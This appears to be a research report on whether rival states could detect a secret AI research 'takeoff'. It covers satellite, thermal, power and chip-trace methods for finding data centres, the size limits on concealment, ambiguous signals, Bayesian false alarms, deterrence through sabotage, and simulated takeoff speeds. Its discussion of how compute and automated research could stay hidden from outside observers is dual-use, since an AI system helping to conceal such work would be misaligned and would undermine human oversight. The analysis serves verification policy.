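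*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) treats hiding a new data centre and hiding the use of a known one as separate problems. To discover a new data centre, outsiders have to find the building, its power supply or the chips that went into it. At a known one, they have to work out what the chips are computing. A software-only takeoff could run entirely in known data centres, so finding every data centre in a country would not rule one out.

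### Estimating a site's size from its cooling

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and a modern AI data centre produces so much that its cooling equipment usually extends outside the building. Epoch AI relies on this for its Frontier Data Centers Hub, a public database of large sites. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. They then estimate how much power the computers can use:

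computer power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses features visible from above, such as the number and width of the fans. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power equipment. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit document implied.

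To estimate compute from power, analysts also need to know which chips the facility contains. They usually infer the type from the owner's recent purchases, then calculate how many of those chips the power could support. They convert the result to H100-equivalents, counting one for every 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second that the chips can perform at 8-bit precision.

Product specifications suggest that a cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Epoch AI's estimates fell between 77% and 118% of the reference values it could find, but it had adjusted the model using some of the same data, which accounts for some of the agreement. Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Some buildings,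 including those built to Amazon's standard design, have no obvious external cooling. Amazon's design can house tens of thousands of AI chips, although Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

A site's compute can also grow much faster than its cooling. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site had 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computers in September 2026. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Compute would grow by a factor of 4.5 while power grew by only two thirds, because newer chips do more computation per watt. An observer who tracked only the cooling equipment would miss most of the increase in compute.

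### Following a site and finding one

Satellite images work best when analysts already know where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, from bare ground to a nearly finished roof. The developer, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then postponed completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fitted the images better.

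The earliest image in the series, taken in May 2024, five months before the announcement, showed two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, with nothing to suggest a data centre. The study concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding data centres without prior leads, because even very large ones can look too generic. Such photographs are also poorly suited to monitoring finished sites, where little changes from month to month except the vehicles outside.

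Infrared images might do better, since they show heat directly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) called them particularly promising for finding concealed data centres because the chips' heat is difficult to mask, though the paper reviewed methods and did not carry out a search. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging as future work, and notes that a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, probably enough to show useful features of a building. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to work out when a site starts operating, but a rival state is unlikely to allow such flights.

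### What the public databases cover

In November 2025, Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the hub covered 45% of deployed AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. The hub now lists 96 sites totaling 15.1 GW of computer power.

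The other 55% is not necessarily hidden, and a team that searched for every site would find more of it. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States, and says that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

But the 45% is also a poor guide to how much of a secret programme outsiders would find, because the search usually starts from public information. Epoch AI learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon was building data centres in Mississippi. Its analysts searched images of the right county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings with an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. A government trying to hide a site would avoid announcements and public permits, and its buildings might not resemble any known design. Intelligence agencies have other sources and probably better images, so public work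 sets at best a minimum on what a rival state could find.

Outsiders do not agree on how much computing power China has in total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* called the question unanswered and tried to count every chip the country had obtained by any route. In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimated the total from the computing needs of Chinese AI models and services. That estimate included 45,000 H100-equivalents for government surveillance, industrial systems and uses close to the military. ChinaTalk said it trusted this figure least because military AI leaves essentially no public trace.

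### Power, purchases and people

Electricity supply is harder to disguise than a building's purpose. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues note that even public satellite images show the transmission lines serving aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much power as a large data centre. They think it unlikely that any large data centre is currently powered through buried lines. An observer who sees transmission lines can tell that something nearby uses a lot of electricity, but not what it is.

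Utility records are more informative, since a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night while most commercial buildings do not. Wasil and colleagues suggest using a site's energy consumption to estimate roughly how much computation it performs. They expect this method to catch only large violations. It would also require grid data, which a rival would have to share or another state would have to steal.

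Chip purchases also leave records. Manufacturers and distributors know who bought their chips, customs offices record shipments, and banks can flag unusually large payments. A country that imports far more chips than its known data centres could use presumably has chips somewhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends relying mainly on chip tracking, because few companies make AI chips and secret data centres may be difficult to detect. It adds that better training methods will let a large project be spread across several data centres, so a search for single large sites could miss it.

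Smuggling shows the limits of these records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Epoch AI also reports that American prosecutors have separately accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting Nvidia chips worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of servers and networking at $26 billion per gigawatt of computer power, so $3 billion would equip about 115 MW, or very roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips probably cost more, so the true number would be lower. The trade data exposed the discrepancy, but the analysis did not appear until September 2026, and customs totals do not show which buildings the chips went to.

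Human sources can fill some of these gaps, because a large site needs people. Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, about one every three hours. Many common faults need someone to unplug, clean or replace a part by hand. Technicians, builders and researchers know something about the project, and their neighbours may too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and people close to them, and financial intelligence to detect hiring and chip rentals.

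Wasil and colleagues cite the American programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three whistleblowers received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which settled the case in 2016. They could approach their own government under legal protection, whereas an employee of a secret state project would have to approach a foreign one. Wasil and colleagues accept that a determined state might block such contact and suggest regular in-person interviews, which would require the state's agreement. Human sources are still valuable because they could explain what a site is for as well as where it is.

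### How small a site outsiders could find

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, tried to estimate how small a data centre would have to be for these methods to miss it. For each size of site, they asked what equipment it would need and how many ordinary buildings have the same equipment. Their size limits depend mostly on cooling.

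A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 MW and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it typically needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to attract attention.

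A site with 1,000 chips and 1 MW of power can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning. Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but those pictures also show only the outside.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Ordinary users with similar power demand | Detection without concealment |
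|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Factories, cryptocurrency mines, large hospitals and campuses | Mostly possible |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses | Not feasible from images or power use |

The number of similar buildings matters as much as the sharpness of the images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW. That is probably too low, but it still suggests that analysts could check them one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and these counts exclude other facilities that draw power steadily, such as cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known mining sites, some of which use up to 500 MW.

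Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a detection method wrongly flags one ordinary building in 1,000. In a country with a million candidate buildings, it would produce a list of about 1,000 false alarms, and investigators would have to pick out the hidden site from among them. Combining methods shortens the list, because a building that looks ordinary may use a suspicious amount of power, and other evidence may show that a steady power user is a paper mill.

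The evidence for the limit of 10,000 is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software identified every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to set a precise threshold, and success with known data centres does not show how many other buildings the software would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists regards automated detection as still mostly conceptual. It also has doubts about finding even the largest sites from scratch, which are hard to reconcile with the claim that satellites reliably detect everything above 10 MW. The evidence suggests that a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents usually looks different from its surroundings,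 so outsiders could find it if they searched hard enough.

The limit is really on heat, so a state could hide more computing power within it as chips become more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is right for H100 chips. At the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Google Omaha in 2028, 10 MW would support about 23,000 H100-equivalents.

### What deliberate concealment changes

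These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. A determined state could weaken every physical signature to some extent, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal, though nobody has measured how difficult. They also say that the whole range is very uncertain and that intelligence agencies may be able to do more than public research suggests.

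Koopmanschap and Barten used chip records to set an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them and another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. No hidden cluster could be much larger than that. This is a rather weak limit, because a million H100-equivalents is close to the size of the largest known data centre.

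A state could hide less computing power if governments cooperated. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, estimates that the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide, and the two countries could trace the others through sales records. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. The estimate assumes that both countries let auditors and inspectors in, so it is a poor guide to what either could find today.

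More unusual hiding places do not seem to add much to the computing power a state could hide. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered whether a state could train a leading model under the sea on 100,000 H100-equivalents. They found it possible in principle for a state with ample resources, but comparatively unlikely, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance.

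### What research a hidden site could support

The largest known data centre by compute is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch AI puts at 1.112 million H100-equivalents. A hidden site at the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range would have about 9% of that. The table compares the sizes by how long each would need to repeat the 54 days of Llama 3 training, and by how many research projects with 1,000 H100-equivalents each could run at once. (Barnett's trend puts a typical innovation of 2028 at about that level.)

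| Site | Share of Colossus 2 | Time to repeat 54 days of Llama 3 training | Projects at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 0.9% | 88 days | 10 |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 9% | 9 days | 100 |
| Colossus 2 | 100% | 19 hours | About 1,100 |

The times optimistically assume that larger clusters work as efficiently as Meta's did. Even so, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be a serious research facility. The leading data centres were that size in mid-2024, and the highest estimate of the number of chips used to train GPT-4.5 is also 100,000. With 10,000, researchers could test many ideas and train a respectable model, but they could not confirm that a new method works in the largest training runs.

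Whether a hidden site of 100,000 chips could sustain a takeoff depends on how much AI research relies on experiments. If a leading developer with about as many chips as OpenAI could run millions of AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate, the hidden site could run at least tens of thousands, but it would have far less capacity to test their ideas. With 35% of its chips set aside for experiments, it would have about 12 for each of 3,000 human researchers, compared with 200 at a developer with 1.7 million H100-equivalents. This shortage would cause the site to fall behind its open competitors unless it could copy them. The disadvantage would be much smaller, and the site more worrying, if AI researchers can manage with few experiments.

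Better algorithms would also let a site of any given size do more. At past rates, efficiency would improve tenfold in two and a half to six years, and a task that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would then need only 10,000. A project that is hard to hide now could by then shrink to a size that outsiders can only just detect, even if the state did not try to conceal it.

A secret site a tenth the size of Colossus 2 would add little to the computing power of a country that already has sites like it. It would matter mainly if an agreement restricted the known sites or opened them to inspection. China has fewer chips, so 100,000 would be a larger share of its total, perhaps a tenth of the number that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to it. Moving that many to a secret site would also take them away from its open laboratories. Either country could instead run the research in data centres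 that its rivals already know about, but it would stay secret only if outsiders couldn't infer what the chips were doing.

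## Whether outsiders could tell a takeoff from ordinary growth

Some analysts think the main difficulty is working out what known chips are being used for. They think a takeoff could happen in buildings that outsiders had watched since construction began, and that it would look like a company serving more customers.

### The same buildings with different work

Running an AI system that does research is inference, as is running a coding assistant that a company sells, so both can use the same chips, in data centres with the same cooling and power lines. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that most construction would come before a takeoff that lasted only a few months. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a site that opened during such a takeoff would probably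 have been under construction before it began.

Knowing who uses a site helps only a little. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, although the site belongs to SpaceXAI, which develops its own models. Colossus 2 has three users. Chips can pass between companies or departments without any visible change to the building.

A developer's use of compute can change quickly. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced a new family of models on 9 July, says that the share of the company's research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI warned that such figures do not measure research progress on their own.

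Suppose coding inference rose from 0.1% to 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute (these shares are invented). At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and used roughly half of them for research and development. Coding inference would therefore have grown from about 850 H100-equivalents to 85,000, slightly more than the largest data centre in the world had in August 2024. An outside observer would probably have seen no sign of this, because the change needed no new building and the chips would have been drawing power anyway. The first clear public sign was the announcement, which came after the six months were over.

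On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its new Astra model to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested that it might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in a set of reinforcement learning workloads the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that the total fell by only about 2%. Roughly an eighth of the chips moved to different models in one week, but someone who could measure only the total would hardly have noticed.

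In that case OpenAI moved chips between research projects. Taking chips away from customers would be harder to hide, because the service would become slower or more expensive unless the company had chips to spare.

### The pace of ordinary growth

If a takeoff did need new hardware, outsiders would have to distinguish the extra construction from the existing boom. Global AI computing capacity is often said to double every seven months. Emberson got this figure in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* by fitting a trend to chip sales since 2022. That period includes 2023, when quarterly additions of capacity grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI. Since 2024, capacity has doubled about every nine months.

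| Measure | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2022 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 9 months | 2.5 times |
| Largest single site, by computing capacity | Since August 2024 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Largest single site, by power | Since mid-2024 | 10 months | 2.3 times |

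Epoch AI bases the ten-month figure on power alone, so it understates the growth in computing capacity, as at Google Omaha. The largest site by power also may not be the largest by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November, with about 1,037 MW, although Colossus 2 has more computing capacity.

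Individual companies grow less smoothly than the industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. Broadcom had sold more chips and moved to a more powerful type, but a foreign analyst who saw only the jump might reasonably have been alarmed.

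Suppose a company normally quadruples its compute in a year but would expand it eightfold in a takeoff. After three months, it would have 1.4 times its original compute in the ordinary case and 1.7 times in a takeoff, a difference of about 19%. Estimates based on cooling equipment can be off by a factor of two for a single site. Some of that error would cancel out if analysts measured the same site repeatedly in the same way, but they would still need most of a year to be confident that the company was growing faster than usual.

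A count of H100-equivalents could also understate growth in what the chips can do. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Those chips could run more AI researchers, and more customers' agents, than an outsider would estimate from the count.

### Signs other than hardware

An outsider might be able to distinguish training from inference by a site's power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, which can make power use rise and fall within seconds. Chips that answer customers' requests work more independently, and their load tends to follow customers' daily activity. An outsider with detailed readings might notice when a training run ended, or that a site was as busy at four in the morning as at noon. But a busy night wouldn't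 prove that AIs were doing research, since customers also leave agents running overnight. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction even harder, because the model spends much of its training generating attempts, which is inference.

If a company had far more computing power than its customers could be using, it might be running a large AI research workforce. But leading developers already have a large gap between compute and sales. In 2024, OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion and, according to Epoch AI, spent about $1.8 billion on inference and about $5 billion on research compute. An observer would have to detect a change in the gap, which requires knowing how many chips the company needs for a given amount of business.

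That number also keeps changing. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped rewrite the programs that run on the company's chips, and that this and related work cut the cost of serving customers by 20%. If half of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents were serving customers and the number needed fell by the same 20%, about 170,000 would have been freed with no change in sales. That is more than Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could plausibly hide in a secret site. OpenAI also wrote that demand was growing faster than capacity, so customers presumably took up most of the saving, but outsiders cannot check this.

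Release dates are public but hard to interpret. If a company kept to its usual schedule while its research accelerated, each new model would be a larger improvement than the last. If it stopped releasing its best models, outsiders would see a slowdown, which could have many causes. For two weeks in the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving its own agents, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on models intended for release. A rival looking only at release dates could not have distinguished this pause from a technical failure or a decision to keep the models secret.

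Hiring is also an ambiguous sign, because a company that stops recruiting junior researchers may have automated their work or may be short of money. Continued hiring does not rule out automation either. Tadepalli estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year while AI was taking on more of the research.

Company disclosures are much more informative than any of these. OpenAI says that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about once a month. No hardware trend moves nearly that fast. But only the company can collect such numbers, and a foreign government would have to decide whether to believe them.

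Disclosures can also exaggerate. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, after a short and rather vague instruction. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* later added an employee's explanation that most of the set-up already existed and that Sol had adapted it. He thought Sol's work had saved two senior researchers perhaps two weeks. That is useful, but a rival could easily have taken OpenAI's first account for the start of a takeoff. A company with investors to impress has reasons to publicise results that a secret state project would have reasons to withhold.

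In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics that would make disclosure more systematic. They think outsiders could start by estimating two from public sources: the number of researchers at a company and how it divides its compute. They suggest that governments collect others confidentially, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. If that share rose sharply while the number of researchers fell, automation would be a natural explanation, although the company might also have bought chips for a larger training run. Chan and colleagues stress that the metrics work best in combination because none tracks automation perfectly.

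Confidential reports to a company's own government would not directly help a rival. Even with full access to the reports, the rival would need to know which metric values should worry it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* does not set a clear limit, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its own metrics would trigger restrictions.

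### Secrecy inside a company

Automation may also leave fewer people who could tell outsiders what the chips are doing. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a small group of researchers could direct thousands of AI workers, and that a company can monitor AI workers far more closely than human ones. A company might want secrecy to prevent theft, to avoid provoking competitors, or to keep its government from shutting the project down or taking it over, and the government might itself insist on secrecy. The post concludes that a secret takeoff is somewhat unlikely but plausible.

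An employee who spoke out might not persuade anyone. AI companies make large claims so often that the public could dismiss a warning as just another one. One commenter thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as internal correspondence or records of a model doing research by itself. Another pointed out that frequent false leaks would make a true one harder to recognise.

The post also raises several objections. A company may need customers in order to train its models well, and it needs investors, who like to see growing sales. It could keep selling weaker models, but it would be hard to raise tens of billions of dollars without showing anyone its best one. Foreign intelligence agencies might discover the project anyway, which would weaken a government's case for keeping it secret.

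A commenter doubted that AI would improve suddenly and expected competition to limit the value of a secret lead, since cheaper models can do much of the same work. The author replied that progress could be gradual inside a company and still look sudden to everyone else. The commenter also argued that if only one or two firms were capable of a takeoff, other countries would know which firms to watch, and that the evidence so far counted against secrecy. The amount that OpenAI and Anthropic published about their research in 2026 supports this last point. It is weaker evidence about how either company would behave under government orders, or about a state project. A government that knew which firm to watch would also still have to find out what the firm was doing.

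### What a weak sign is worth

Even a sign that is more common in takeoffs than in ordinary growth may say little, because takeoffs are presumably rare. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a takeoff after an observer has seen a sign:

P(takeoff | sign) = P(sign | takeoff) × P(takeoff) / P(sign)

As an invented example, suppose an observer follows 1,000 large AI projects, 10 of which are in a takeoff. The observer looks for a widening gap between compute and sales, which appears in 60% of takeoffs and 20% of ordinary projects. The gap will appear in 6 of the 10 takeoffs and 198 of the 990 ordinary projects, so the probability that a project with the gap is in a takeoff is 6/204, or about 3%. That is triple the initial 1%, but ordinary growth is still far more likely.

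The observer could wait for more signs. The table assumes that each further sign is as informative as the first and independent of it.

| Signs required | Takeoffs flagged, out of 10 | Ordinary projects flagged, out of 990 | Chance that a flagged project is a takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 198 | 3% |
| Two | 3.6 | 40 | 8% |
| Three | 2.2 | 8 | 21% |

Requiring three signs removes most of the false alarms but misses almost eight of the ten takeoffs. Real signs would be less useful than this because they are not independent. Even without a takeoff, a surge in demand for AI products might lead a company to build more data centres, bring forward a release and say less about its methods.

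The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If that is 20% instead of 1%, a single sign raises it to 43%. One per cent may well be too low for a leading American laboratory in late 2026, given how much research AI already does there, but nobody has a record of past takeoffs from which to calculate the right figure. Two governments could therefore draw very different conclusions from the same satellite image, depending on how likely each already thought a takeoff was.

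### Deterrence that depends on observation

Errors of this kind would be dangerous if states were ready to act on what they saw. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe such a situation in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state that built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten every other state because it might use the system to dominate them or lose control of it. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, military strikes. If every state expected this, none would make an aggressive bid for dominance.

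Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. Under MAIM a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it has to know how far the rival has got. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line.

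AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) develops this objection. If the United States saw China stockpiling advanced chips, it might conclude that China was racing ahead and then sabotage its data centres, even if China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. American agencies might also watch the chips closely but miss a powerful new model design. Fear of missing something could push each side to strike early, especially if it thought the other was about to do the same.

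The article's main example of a missed sign is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. DeepSeek used much less money and infrastructure than American companies did for leading models, and it gave better algorithms as one reason. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. This is good evidence that outsiders who focus on hardware can misjudge a rival's software, but weaker evidence that a takeoff could stay hidden, because R1 was a single strong model and DeepSeek released it publicly.

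Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that poor visibility would destabilise any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. States would have reasons to spy on and sabotage each other anyway. MAIM would at least encourage them to discuss red lines, begin with limited sabotage and agree on ways to inspect one another's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja also think red lines do not have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival seems to want to test that threshold.

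They are right that MAIM did not create the visibility problem, but the threat of attack gives a government reason to hold back only if it expects rivals to notice a takeoff and to leave ordinary projects alone. In the invented example above, a state that attacked whenever it saw a single sign would hit 198 ordinary projects and 6 takeoffs. A government facing such a rival would gain little safety by restraining its laboratories. Inspections could help, but they would require much more cooperation than the basic form of MAIM, which relies on spying.

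The trigger that Hendrycks and Khoja suggest is also hard to see from outside. They want to deter fully autonomous AI research, rather than research in which AI assists people. OpenAI reported in September that people still set its research priorities, and that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. If those interventions stopped, the research could cross the proposed line without any change to the data centre. A rival would need sources inside the company to find out, and the company could not easily tell whether those sources were checking on its progress or stealing its methods.

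## Whether a warning would arrive in time

A government that spots a rival's takeoff still has to check the evidence and act on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeoff puts a rival beyond reach after six months. If outsiders need three months to notice it, two to confirm it and two to respond, they are a month too late, even though they saw everything they needed to see. The warning time, three months in this case, has to cover both confirmation and response. A warning is useful only if

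time to detect + time to confirm + time to respond < time until a response comes too late

The right-hand side could be years if a takeoff has to wait for construction, or months if it runs on chips already installed.

### The speed of a software-only takeoff

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated the faster case. The simulation starts on the day a laboratory deploys AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, the stock of chips stays fixed, AI does all the research, and nobody pauses for safety checks or legal advice. They ran it many times, drawing four inputs at random from wide ranges.

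| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the speed of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Return to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 orders of magnitude | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from adding parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

At the middle value of p, twice as much AI labour makes research about 23% faster. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling every three months, counting gains in capability as well as efficiency. If the pace then jumps eightfold, a doubling takes 11 days. At the middle values of p and r, the next doubling is about 3% shorter. The return r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 about a sixth of the way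 there, and progress slows from then on.

| Progress, in years at the recent pace | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden would trust these figures to one significant digit at most. The years in the table are years of overall AI progress, and three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. They attribute half of overall progress to growing compute, so software alone has to make six years' worth of its usual gains to count as three years.

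To do that in one year, software must improve at six times its usual speed, and to do it in four months, at 18 times. The range Davidson and Houlden chose for the initial jump already puts the speed above sixfold in about 60% of draws, so the 57% largely follows from that choice. The same range puts the speed above 18-fold in only about 21% of draws, so the four-month result depends much more on acceleration after the jump. The evidence for the jump is thin. Five AI researchers in one survey gave answers that imply a tenfold speed-up of software when asked about the total, and 28-fold when asked about each source of speed separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower middle value to be conservative.

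They also tried two more realistic versions. Allowing time to retrain models from scratch changed the results by no more than two percentage points. In the other version, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before taking it over completely. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, probably because this version starts with a higher r and more room for improvement. But a gradual start would also give outsiders several years of milder acceleration in which to notice the change.

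In these results, Davidson and Houlden account for the limit on experiments only indirectly. They cut r from about 4 to 1.7 to allow for the fixed stock of chips, then to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen over time. They set the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments at 1, so research speed has no ceiling, and they ran no simulation with a lower value.

The equation in Davidson's note on compute bottlenecks gives a rough idea of the effect of a lower value. The simulated workforce supplies 900 times the original labour, or about 230 times after discounting for duplicated work. In the table, labour and experiments have equal weights, the number of experiments is fixed and the initial speed is assumed to last.

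| ρ | Elasticity (σ) | Initial speed of software progress | Time to make three years of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 times | 5 months |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 7.5 times | 10 months |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.3 times | 17 months |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 36 months |

At ρ = −0.4, progress can reach at most 5.7 times its original pace, and no number of AI researchers can fit three years of progress into one unless better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. The dispute over experiments therefore matters even to a government that no longer expects to see a software-only takeoff in satellite images, because the answer determines whether spies and whistleblowers would have about five months or well over a year to provide a warning.

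### When construction would show

Large data centres take longer than that to build. Among the American sites that Epoch AI was tracking in November 2025, the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The shortest time was the developer's projection for Colossus 2. By August 2026 that site had 946 MW for its computers alone, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, so with cooling included it had probably passed a gigawatt.

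Land clearing is usually the first thing an observer can see. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show it and cover a site about every three days, weather permitting. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building will start operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if it still lacks cooling or power. An observer who missed the earlier stages would therefore still have about five months' warning.

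A site can be useful long before it is complete. Colossus 2 reached 200 MW in six months, compared with around 15 months for other large training clusters, according to estimates reported in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. At the site's later ratio of chips to power, 200 MW would support about 235,000 H100-equivalents. xAI built the site's predecessor even faster, turning a closed Electrolux factory into a 300 MW data centre in 122 days, according to CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World*. There was no land to clear, so an outsider would have had about four months' warning at best.

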